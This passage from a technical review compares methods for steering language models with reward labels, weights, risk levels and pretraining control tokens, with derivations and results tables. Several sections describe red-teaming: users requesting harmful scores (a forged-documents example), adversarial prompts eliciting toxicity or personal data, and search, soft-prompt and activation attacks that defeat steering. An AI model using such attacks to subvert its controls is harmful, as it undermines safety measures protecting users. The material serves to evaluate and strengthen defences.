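The filter keeps a response if it is in the top 30% on at least one reward. If the rescaled scores are normally distributed, the cut-off is about 0.5. The filter then keeps a response that scores 1.2 for harmlessness and −2 for helpfulness, but removes one that scores 0.4 on both, even though it is above average on each. When two rewards are independent, the filter removes about half the responses ($0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$). Filtering made little difference in practice. Yang and colleagues still got most of the second stage's improvement when they trained on the new responses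 without filtering them.

### Turning weights into requested scores

The simplest rule would set the requested score for each reward at a fraction of that reward's range equal to its weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the prompt would request a score 80% of the way from the minimum to the maximum on the first reward and 20% of the way on the second. Yang and colleagues found that this works poorly and derived a better rule from a simplified optimisation problem.

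Let $z_i$ be the reward the model obtains, rescaled so that 0 is the minimum and 1 the maximum. Suppose the model can reach any combination that satisfies $\sum_i z_i^p \le 1$ for some $p > 1$. With two rewards and $p = 2$, the front is then a quarter circle. The user wants the point on it with the highest weighted sum:

$$\max_{z \ge 0} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^p \le 1.$$

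At the best point, a small increase in any $z_i$ must add to the weighted sum in proportion to how much of the limit it uses up. With Lagrange multiplier $u$, this means $w_i = u\,p\,z_i^{p-1}$, so $z_i$ is proportional to $w_i^{1/(p-1)}$. Scaling the values so that they exactly meet the limit gives

$$z_i = \frac{w_i^{1/(p-1)}}{\left(\sum_j w_j^{p/(p-1)}\right)^{1/p}}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is $w_i / \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.825$, and the two values are 0.97 and 0.24.

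As $p$ grows, the quarter circle bulges towards the corner of a square. At $p = \infty$ the assumed front is the corner itself, so both rewards can be at their maximum together and the weights no longer matter. Yang and colleagues therefore add an adjustment that lowers the request for any reward with less than an equal share of the weight:

$$z_i = \min(1, N w_i).$$

With two rewards weighted 0.8 and 0.2, this gives 1 and 0.4. This is more a practical choice than a result of the optimisation, because the weights enter only through the adjustment.

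The last step converts $z_i$ back into a score, $R_i = r_i^{\min} + z_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min})$. RiC's rescaled rewards range from about −4 to 4, which gives the following requests.

| Rule | Share of range for weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Scores for weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Scores for equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80% and 20% | 2.4 and −2.4 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| $p = 2$ | 97% and 24% | 3.8 and −2.1 | 1.7 and 1.7 |
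| $p = \infty$ | 100% and 40% | 4.0 and −0.8 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

As the last column shows, the proportional rule sets average targets for both rewards when a user cares equally about them, even if the model could do better on both at once. The other two rules avoid this problem, and Yang and colleagues found that they performed about equally well. The main experiments used $p = \infty$ because it is simpler.

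The $p = \infty$ rule depends heavily on extrapolation. If rewards are normally distributed, only about one response in 30,000 scores 4 or more on a given reward, so a dataset of 160,000 responses would contain about five such responses and almost certainly none that score 4 on both rewards. The 4.0 in the prompt therefore works as an instruction to score as high as possible, and the user can't expect responses to reach 4.

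The derivation also assumes the shape of the front instead of measuring it, and assumes that each reward increases linearly with the score requested for it, whatever scores the prompt requests for the others. Neither assumption has to hold exactly for the rule to be useful, but the weights have no precise meaning as a result. For example, a weight of 0.8 doesn't guarantee the response that would maximise $0.8\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2$.

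The difference is largest when one weight is 0. In weighted-sum reinforcement learning, training ignores helpfulness if its weight is 0, whereas under either of RiC's rules the model is prompted for the lowest helpfulness score in the range. This may explain some odd replies among Yang and colleagues' examples, such as those to a user who wanted help getting a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggested forged documents, which illustrates their warning that malicious users could request harmful scores. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice about applying for jobs. With all the weight on harmlessness, it asked what a "fake identity" was, though a clear refusal would also have been harmless and would have been more helpful.

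### Results with Llama 2

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two tasks. The assistant task used HH-RLHF, with separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The summarisation task used 14,900 Reddit posts, with two reward models for human preference and one for faithfulness to the post. They varied the reward weights, generated responses to 2,000 test prompts and plotted the average rewards as a curve for each method.

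Rewards-in-Context (RiC) tests four pairs of rewards: harmlessness and helpfulness, humor and helpfulness, and, for summarization, each of two preference rewards with faithfulness. RiC offered better combinations of the two rewards than weighted-sum reinforcement learning or rewarded soups for all four pairs. For humor and helpfulness, and for one of the summarization pairs, it did this with SFT on the original data alone. Generating new data improved the trade-off for the other two pairs. RiC also outperformed MODPO, an extension of DPO to several rewards, which failed to balance the two objectives on the summarization task.

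Surprisingly, SFT beat PPO at raising the rewards that PPO trains on. Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the summarization results. The original Llama 2 scored well on faithfulness, but SFT on the preferred summaries made it less faithful, and PPO started from that weakened model. RiC started from the original model and could recover its faithfulness when the prompt specified a high score. If this is right, part of RiC's advantage comes from its starting point, and PPO might also have done better starting from the original model. The KL penalty, which RiC did not have, may also have limited PPO by penalizing movement away from the SFT model.

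Another weakness of the evaluation is that the reward models used for the labels also scored the test responses. The curves show that RiC raises these scores efficiently, but not whether it exploits the reward models' mistakes. The harmlessness and helpfulness models were both based on GPT-2 Large, which is much smaller and older than the model whose responses they scored.

With equal weights on three rewards (harmlessness, helpfulness and humor), RiC had the most balanced scores of the methods tested. Models trained with reinforcement learning on a single reward did well on that reward and worse on the others. RiC also worked on smaller language models and on an image generator, where the trade-off was between visual appeal and file size.

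The method failed when the rewards were positively correlated. Yang and colleagues tried two similar preference models, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and then verbosity and complexity in summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Changing the weights didn't produce a clear front in either case. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to follow one score and ignore the other. This matters more for the summaries, because a user might well want a long summary in simple language, while two similar preference models leave little to trade off. The same problem could affect closely related attribute labels, such as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

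### What the savings in computation mean

Yang and colleagues report the computation for the harmlessness and helpfulness experiment in GPU-hours.

| Method | GPU-hours | Trade-offs available |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum reinforcement learning | 1,477.1 | Five |
| Rewarded soups | 622.7 | Any weights |
| RiC, original data only | 54.0 | Any weights |
| RiC, one round of new data | 103.6 | Any weights |
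| RiC, two rounds of new data | 153.2 | Any weights |

The paper's headline claim is that RiC needs only about 10% of the GPU-hours of weighted-sum reinforcement learning. RiC took 153.2 hours and weighted-sum reinforcement learning took 1,477.1, but the larger figure covers five separate runs of about 295 hours each, one for each set of weights. For a developer who needs only one trade-off, RiC with two rounds of new data therefore saves about half the computation. The saving grows with the number of trade-offs because RiC's training time stays the same.

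Most of RiC's computation goes into the new data. Each round added 49.6 hours, nearly as much as the first stage, even though it involved only 4,000 training steps compared with 20,000. If the steps take the same time in both stages, training accounts for about 11 of those hours, and generating and scoring responses for most of the rest. Reinforcement learning also requires generating and scoring responses, but on a larger scale. Conditioning on the original data alone takes less than a fifth of the computation of one PPO run.

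Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with constrained training, which adjusts the weight on harm during a single run. That would be the fair comparison for a developer with one limit in mind, who would need one constrained run instead of five weighted ones.

### Conditioning on weights with reinforcement learning

A developer can keep the conditioning label but replace SFT with reinforcement learning. Kaiwen Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, fine-tune one model with rewards for many sets of weights. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, explain that the method uses the weights twice, to condition the model and to weight the rewards during training. In its simplest form, the program draws weights $w$ at random, gives them to the model along with the prompt,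 and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,\,x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)}\left[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, w)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

For each set of weights, the exact solution is the familiar one for KL-penalised reinforcement learning:

$$p^*(y \mid x, w) \propto p_0(y \mid x) \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

Suppose response A scores 1 point higher than response B on helpfulness but 2 points lower on harmlessness, and $\beta = 0.5$. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, A leads by $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ points, and training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.4/0.5} \approx 2.2$. With a weight of 0.2, A trails by 1.4 points, and training multiplies the odds by about 0.06.

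When a response misses the request, RiC only relabels it, as SteerLM does, or filters it out. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of writing that response under the label that was in the prompt. It also doesn't depend on how often a label occurs in a dataset, because the program can draw any weights and the model generates its own examples. Unlike scores, weights can't describe an impossible response. The drawback is that the model has to generate and score responses throughout training.

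Kaiwen Wang and colleagues tested their method on two summarisation datasets and reported that it produced better trade-offs than existing approaches. An earlier workshop version, *Conditioned Language Policy*, describes the method as combining multi-task training with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small share of a model's parameters.

Two other methods from 2024 are closer to SFT. According to Karouzos and Aletras, Controllable Preference Optimization teaches a model to follow requested attribute scores, much as RiC does. Directional Preference Alignment represents the user's preference as a direction, or set of relative weights on the rewards, and uses rejection sampling to choose training responses that score well under those weights. This approach falls between training on every labelled response and running reinforcement learning.

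Some users can't put numbers on their preferences. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) describes a version of DPO that conditions on a few of a user's choices between pairs of responses. A second network takes these choices as input and outputs multipliers for the language model's parameters.

### Does the model respond to the weights?

Reinforcement learning gives the model a reason to use its label, but Karouzos and Aletras found that a label written in the prompt can still have little effect. They compared several ways of giving a model its weights, using a common training setup based on GRPO. Their own method, LambdaMix, trains one adapter per reward. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes the output of a frozen model. The weights $\lambda_t$ determine how much of each adapter goes into each layer:

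$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} \sum_{t} \lambda_t B_t A_t.$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen layer, $B_t A_t$ is the adapter for reward $t$, and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scaling factor. LambdaMix resembles rewarded soups, except that it trains the adapters together and in mixed form, so training improves the same mixtures that users request.

They trained the models to be helpful and harmless, then tested each at 11 settings, from all the weight on one reward to all on the other. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Prompt conditioning is their version of Kaiwen Wang and colleagues' method, in which the weights are written as text. A reversal is a step that raises the weight on a reward but lowers its average score. Each reward has ten steps. Hypervolume measures the area of outcomes that the settings match or beat, so a better front has a larger hypervolume.

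| Measure | Prompt conditioning | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|
| Range of average helpfulness | 0.300 | 1.931 |
| Range of average harmlessness | 0.379 | 1.982 |
| Reversals in helpfulness | 3 | 1 |
| Reversals in harmlessness | 2 | 0 |
| Settings that no other setting beats on both rewards | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Hypervolume | 0.776 | 0.874 |

With prompt conditioning, moving the reward weights from one extreme to the other changed helpfulness by only 0.3 points, and three of the ten steps moved it in the wrong direction. LambdaMix's range was more than five times as large. Its advantage was narrower on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where its range for harmlessness was 0.319, compared with 0.296 for the best alternative. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that chooses between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

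At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both rewards than all ten models that Karouzos and Aletras trained for one fixed trade-off each. Those ten included models trained for helpfulness alone, which should be hard to beat on that reward. They had probably not reached their best possible scores, so this result may understate what separate runs can achieve.

LambdaMix rescales each reward within every group of sampled responses before applying the weights, so the same weights can trade raw points of one reward for another at different rates on different prompts. The rescaling improved the Pareto front on all four models but made the weights harder to interpret.

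Karouzos and Aletras discuss RiC but did not test it, and all the conditioned models in their comparison were trained with reinforcement learning. Their results don't show whether SFT on labelled scores would have given users more or less control on the same models. They do show that reinforcement learning isn't enough to make a written label effective.

### Conditioning on a level of risk

Weighted sums and the limit in Dai and colleagues' constrained training both use average rewards. An average can hide rare but severe harm when many other responses are very safe. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that lets users choose how much to emphasize the worst responses.

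They measure the worst responses with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of responses. Suppose ten responses to a prompt have safety scores of 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 2 and −4. Their average is 6, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ only the two worst count, and the CVaR is −1. A small $\alpha$ therefore makes training focus on rare failures, while $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average.

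Selecting the worst responses directly is awkward for an algorithm that works by gradients. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula for a score $Z$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta} \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold below which the worst responses fall, which is 2 in the example. Only the response that scored −4 is below it, by 6 points, so the expectation is 0.6 and the formula gives $2 - 0.6/0.2 = -1$, as before. During training, a small network predicts the threshold from the prompt and $\alpha$, and PPO updates the language model. The program draws $\alpha$ from five values between 0.1 and 0.9, and the score includes the usual KL penalty.

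Liu and colleagues tried three ways of giving the model its $\alpha$: explaining it in the prompt, using it to adjust the final layer, and using it to adjust the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Both adjustments worked better than the prompt, which is consistent with Karouzos and Aletras' results. Adjusting the attention layers worked slightly better than adjusting the final layer and became the default. On a 70-million-parameter model, it added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time per update. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it added 25% to that time.

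The main test used values of $\alpha$ that did not occur in training. The table shows safety results for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Each column gives the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of 64 responses per prompt. The scores are negated outputs of a cost model, so higher is safer. Most entries have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across five training runs.

| Model | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ |
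|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with $\alpha$ in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Blend of two models trained for nearby values | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| One model trained for $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| One model trained for $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each $\alpha$ | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

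The conditioned model did almost exactly as well as separate models trained for each value. The results were similar for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model judged the responses on safety, it chose those of the separate models in 52% to 56% of comparisons. These small differences are good evidence that one conditioned model can replace several separate ones.

Blending the predictions of two separate models was less successful, and Liu and colleagues explain why. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of the time and a permissive one gives a dangerous answer 98% of the time, while each gives a balanced answer only 1% of the time. Blending multiplies the two models' probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 100%, which gives the balanced answer only about 5%. The blend mostly gives one of the two extreme answers, whereas a conditioned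 model can learn the balanced answer directly.

It is less clear that users gain anything from changing $\alpha$ on this task. The model trained only for $\alpha = 0.1$ was within 0.06 points of the conditioned model in every column, well inside the variation between runs. Raising the conditioned model's setting from 0.16 to 0.46 also lowered the average score of its worst fifth of responses from 8.55 to 6.12. Users might accept less protection in return for more helpful or varied answers, but Liu and colleagues scored each task on a single measure, so they can't show whether a higher setting provides them. Adjusting $\alpha$ seemed more useful for writing positive film reviews. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained for 0.1 scored 0.79, although the standard deviations were 0.20 or more.

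Training has to cover the range of settings that users will request. Liu and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the shortfall at an untrained setting is at most $\varepsilon + 2Lh$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall at the trained settings, $h$ is the largest gap between neighbouring trained settings, and $L$ measures how quickly results can change with $\alpha$. Their value for $L$ grows in proportion to $1/\alpha_{\min}$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest setting allowed, so the guarantee is weakest for the most cautious models. In practice, poor coverage had little effect. A model trained only on settings up to 0.5 scored 9.01 at 0.8, while the model trained on the full range scored 9.19.

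Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no general procedure for choosing $\alpha$. Its value determines which responses training focuses on improving, but does not set a required level of safety for them. A developer who needs the worst 1% of responses to stay below a certain level of harm would still have to check this by testing the finished model.

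## Labelling text during pretraining

SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context and the other fine-tuning methods start from a model that has already learned to imitate its pretraining text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) labels the pretraining text instead. Korbak, Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning comes too late to undo some unwanted behaviour, because large models are slow to forget their training data. Deleting the bad text before pretraining avoids this, but the model also loses useful knowledge. Labelling the text lets the model learn from it without reproducing it by default. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) presents this method and KL-penalised reinforcement learning as two ways of conditioning a model on human preferences.

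### A label before every sentence

A scoring program first rates every segment of the training text, where a segment is a sentence of ordinary prose or a line of code. Segments that meet a cut-off get a control token for "good" in front of them, and the rest get one for "bad". The model then trains on the labelled documents with the ordinary pretraining loss. For a document with segments $x^1, \dots, x^m$ and control tokens $c^1, \dots, c^m$, training maximises

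$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^m, x^m).$$

To generate text, the user starts with the good token. Korbak and colleagues call this conditional training.

CTRL put one control code at the start of each sequence. Labelling each segment worked substantially better, probably because a two-valued label adds very little information to a document of several thousand words but much more to a single sentence. Segment labels are also more precise, since one insult in a long article doesn't make the rest of it bad.

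The loss covers the control tokens as well as the text, so the model also learns to predict which label comes next. After an insulting sentence, it will tend to predict another bad token. Korbak and colleagues therefore set the probability of the bad token to zero during generation. For code, the model could still produce a good token before each new line, and a program removed these tokens afterwards. For prose, they blocked both tokens, so only the first sentence had a label.

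They also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled during training. One of their measures of general ability was how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, whose text contains no control tokens. They conjecture that a model trained only on labelled sentences predicts unlabelled text badly because it differs from the training data. Leaving out 1% of the labels slightly improved the match with GPT-3 and had a negligible effect on unwanted content. The unlabelled sentences may also have helped the model write prose, in which only the first sentence had a label.

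### Four other uses of the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other objectives that use the same scores. One of these, filtering, averages the scores within each document, discards documents below a cut-off and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same amount of text.

Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good segments and lowers that of bad ones. With $R(x^i)$ as the score of segment $i$ and $t$ as the cut-off, it maximises

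$$\sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t} \sum_j \log\big(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\big),$$

where $x^i_j$ is token $j$ of the segment and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. That term penalises every token in a bad sentence, including ordinary words that had nothing to do with the low score.

Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but gives better segments more weight:

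$$\sum_i \exp\!\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big) \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}).$$

The weights in these experiments were too even to change much, although in theory the method should do well because the weight has the same form as the exponential factor in the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. For toxicity, the reward ranged from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still had 37% of the weight of a harmless one. Korbak and colleagues chose $\beta$ after trying several values, which suggests that stronger weighting gave no better trade-off between clean text and general ability.

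Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward in this formula with the reward minus its predicted value. An extra output layer on the same model predicts this value at every token, much like the value baseline in PPO.

### Results on toxicity, personal data and code style

Every model used the 124-million-parameter architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Each of the three tasks had its own scoring tool.

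| Task | Training text | Score | Segments labelled "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Probability of toxicity according to Detoxify, a classifier | Probability above about 0.0006 |
| Personal data | Documents from the Pile | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character | Any such detail |
| Code style | Python files from GitHub | Violations of PEP8, the Python style guide, per character | Any violation |

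The toxicity cut-off was so strict that a sentence could get the bad token even if the classifier gave it a very low probability of being toxic. Only exceptionally clean text got the good token.

Korbak and colleagues then sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same tools. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a reduction of 92%. Toxicity was still falling when conditional training ended, so more data might have lowered it further.

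Conditional training was the only objective on the Pareto front between unwanted content and similarity to GPT-3 in all three tasks. Filtering also performed well and produced the cleanest code, but it moved the model furthest from GPT-3 in two of the tasks. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but had little effect on the other two problems. Both forms of weighted regression reduced unwanted content only slightly.

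To test whether the models had learned as much about language in general, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the prose models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100. An untrained network with the same architecture scored 53.4.

| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
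| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training scored within a point of standard pretraining in both columns, and scores vary by about that much between runs. The two weighted regression models may have scored low on toxicity because they trained with batches 16 times as large as the others, so they made about a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. Weighted regression did much better on personal data, where it used ordinary batches.

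Conditional training also slightly beat standard pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, but it did worse on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work. Only filtering matched standard pretraining on HumanEval, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The paper's claim in its abstract that conditional training maintains performance on other tasks is therefore well supported for prose but not for code.

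### Prompts designed to cause failures

Generating without a prompt is an easy test because nothing in the input conflicts with the good token. Korbak and colleagues therefore had InstructGPT write prompts meant to draw out unwanted text. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT wrote new prompts using the most successful earlier ones as examples.

On toxicity and personal data, the average score after ten rounds of attacks was up to ten times lower with conditional training than with standard pretraining. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. The attacks were still becoming more effective against every model after the tenth round, so none of the methods guaranteed a limit on unwanted content.

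The averages also hide some failures. The most effective toxicity prompt produced an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditional one. Conditional training made leaks of personal data less common across the pool of prompts, but the worst prompt found against the conditional model produced 0.058 personal details per character, compared with 0.036 for the standard model.

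One possible reason is that the good token came before the attacker's prompt. If the prompt contained the kind of text labelled bad in training, the model had rarely seen that combination of label and text, and had to give more weight to one or the other.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested adding labels only later in training. They took models that had completed 50% or 90% of standard pretraining and trained them on labelled text for the remaining 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. On personal data, where lower scores are better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. Adding labels late also led to worse results on toxicity and code style.

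The difference was larger under adversarial prompts. On personal data, the model with early labels took ten rounds of prompt writing to reach the level that a model with late labels reached after one.

This is good evidence that labelling more of the training text helps, but weaker evidence that early labels are better in themselves, because the models with late labels also saw fewer labels and had to learn two new tokens. Their performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the change, nearly a third of the shorter run.

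The comparison also differs from normal fine-tuning in ways that could make fine-tuning look either better or worse than it normally would. Developers usually spend far less than 10% of their training budget on fine-tuning, which would leave even less time to learn the labels. But they use carefully chosen conversations, whereas these models continued on the same raw text. Korbak and colleagues also tried KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but left it out because their version was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show that labelled pretraining is better than a well-tuned RLHF model.

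### Source labels and harmfulness tags

Later researchers used other kinds of labels. MeCo (Gao et al., 2025) adds metadata about each document, such as its web address, during pretraining. According to Castillo and colleagues, this makes pretraining more efficient and lets users steer the model at inference, including towards less harmful text. Metadata is easy to obtain because it comes with the documents and needs no scoring model. However, it describes where a text came from, and a reputable site can still contain a harmful passage.

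*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) combines harmfulness tags on text with filtering, rewriting harmful passages and adding examples of refusals. The other three methods could reduce harmful output without the tags, so an improvement from the whole programme doesn't show how much the tags contribute.

With both methods, as with the good and bad tokens, developers have to decide before pretraining what the labels will describe. If users later want to control something else, such as formality, the developers have to repeat pretraining or add a label for it by fine-tuning.

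### A control channel that the text cannot change

Castillo and colleagues tried to remove this restriction with a large, general set of labels. They also moved the labels out of the text, for a reason that follows from how a model predicts words. Suppose every training document comes from one of two sources $s$, Wikipedia or Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source from the context, so its prediction for the next token is

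$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x_{<i})\, p(x_i \mid s, x_{<i}).$$

Whoever writes the context controls $p(s \mid x_{<i})$, the model's estimate of the source, and so in effect sets the label. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model assign a high probability to Reddit as the source, and it will continue in that style.

For example, suppose a rude next sentence has a probability of 50% in a hostile discussion and 1% in a polite one. If the model infers from the context that the discussion is 90% likely to be hostile, the probability of rudeness is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 45\%$. If the developer supplies the label "polite", the model no longer has to infer the tone, and the probability ideally falls to 1%. But the model still conditions on the context in $p(x_i \mid s, x_{<i})$, so hostile text can influence the words even when it can't change the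 label.

Castillo and colleagues built their labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable topic or style. Their autoencoder had found 65,536 features in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They removed features that were unclear or of the wrong frequency, merged similar ones and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 units, which together represent 7,208 features.

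Each segment of pretraining text, about 256 tokens long, came with a list of some units that were active in it and some that were not. A separate network, the encoder, takes this list as input, and the main network uses the encoder's output as it predicts each token. The encoder doesn't receive the text, so an instruction in the prompt can't change how the encoder represents the labels.

If nobody chooses a setting, the model predicts the units for the next segment from the text so far and passes them to the encoder. The context can then influence the labels again. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect doing so to require access to the model's internals.

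### Steering a 3-billion-parameter model

They trained two models this way, MANCELLE-3B and MANCELLE-400M. They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary conversations and on 361,000 replies that GPT-4.1-mini wrote around randomly chosen concepts. A user can request a concept by describing it in one sentence or by supplying example texts with and without it, which a program converts into a setting for the units.

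The main comparison was with Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations. They also trained two further versions of it on the replies written around concepts, with the concept in the prompt. For Prompt SFT, the prompt described the concept in a written instruction. For SteerLM SFT, it listed up to four of the 844 units with levels from 0 to 10, a format borrowed from SteerLM's attribute lists. They also prompted two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, without further training.

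The test covered 100 concepts, such as references to rental services, each combined with ten unrelated instructions. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. In the attacks, which covered 50 of the concepts, an opponent tried to remove the concept from the reply by adding text to the instruction. The search attack repeatedly rewrote this text. The soft-prompt attack optimised four artificial tokens using the model's gradients, which requires access to the model itself. The table gives the share of the original concept score that remained after each of these two attacks.

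| Model and method | Concept | Fluency | Left after search | Left after soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, from a description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% | 81% |
| Pythia, Prompt SFT | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 33% |
| Pythia, SteerLM SFT | 1.13 | 1.06 | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3, prompt only | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 34% |

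Without an attack, Prompt SFT expressed the requested concept more clearly than the separate channel did and wrote slightly more fluent text. Its score also stayed higher than MANCELLE-3B's after the search attack, at 1.41 compared with 1.23. Castillo and colleagues point out that this comparison favours Prompt SFT because it got its instructions in the same form in training and testing. Even so, fine-tuning on labelled replies was enough for strong control when nobody was seriously trying to defeat it.

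Stronger attacks reversed the order. The soft prompt reduced Prompt SFT's score to 0.56 and left MANCELLE-3B's at 1.06. A third attack used reinforcement learning to train another model to write the added text. This attack removed much of the concept without ruining the reply for 21 of the 47 concepts that Prompt SFT had expressed clearly, 11 of 33 for SteerLM SFT, and 2 of 37 for MANCELLE-3B with settings from examples.

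These results support the argument for a separate channel, with some limits. The attacks tried to remove harmless themes, so they don't show whether a user could make the model write something dangerous. The tests also used the maximum steering strength, at which the requested concept alone determines the units for the reply. The model may be easier to attack when it predicts some of those units from the text.

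The channel gives no special protection against someone who can change the model's internal activity. An attack that could alter vectors inside 14 of the model's layers reduced the concept score to 28% of its original value. The judge's ratings of the concept exactly matched human ratings only 60% of the time, although two humans agreed with each other only 54% of the time.

The effect of the strength setting was also uneven. With settings derived from examples, the concept score was 0.27 at strength 0, 0.37 at 3, 0.57 at 4 and 1.31 at 6, so the first half of the range had very little effect. A written description that called for the absence of a concept made the model express it more, because the program picked units related to the concept and did not account for the negation. Reversing the setting derived from examples worked much better. Anyone using such a channel to suppress toxicity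 would therefore have to build the setting carefully.

### The matched comparison at 400 million parameters

MANCELLE-3B and Pythia differ in their pretraining data and architecture. Castillo and colleagues therefore also compared MANCELLE-400M, which has 412 million parameters, with a 399-million-parameter model without an encoder. Both models had the same training documents, number of training steps and fine-tuning.

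MANCELLE-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with a prompt and 0.93 with a small adapter trained for each concept. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal activations gave a concept score of 1.43, but the text was almost unreadable, with a fluency of 0.05. After the attacks on the input, MANCELLE-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

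This is the clearest evidence that the new pretraining recipe improves control, but it doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible, because the ordinary model had neither labels in pretraining nor an encoder. Comparing against a model with the same labels written into its text, as in conditional training, would show how much the encoder adds. The matched comparison also didn't include Prompt SFT, the strongest competing method at the larger model size.

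Better control came with a loss of general ability. MANCELLE-400M averaged 0.154 on six benchmarks, adjusted for guessing, while the ordinary model averaged 0.221. MANCELLE-400M also solved 1% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. MANCELLE-3B was slightly behind Pythia on the same benchmark average (0.317 against 0.338), which Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeating its data nearly ten times. Repetition can't easily explain the gap at 400 million parameters, because both models repeated their data two or three times. The encoder may have used part of the network's capacity. MANCELLE-400M also used an earlier set of 2,074 units, so the loss might be less severe with the 844 chosen later.

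### Cost, choice of labels and scale

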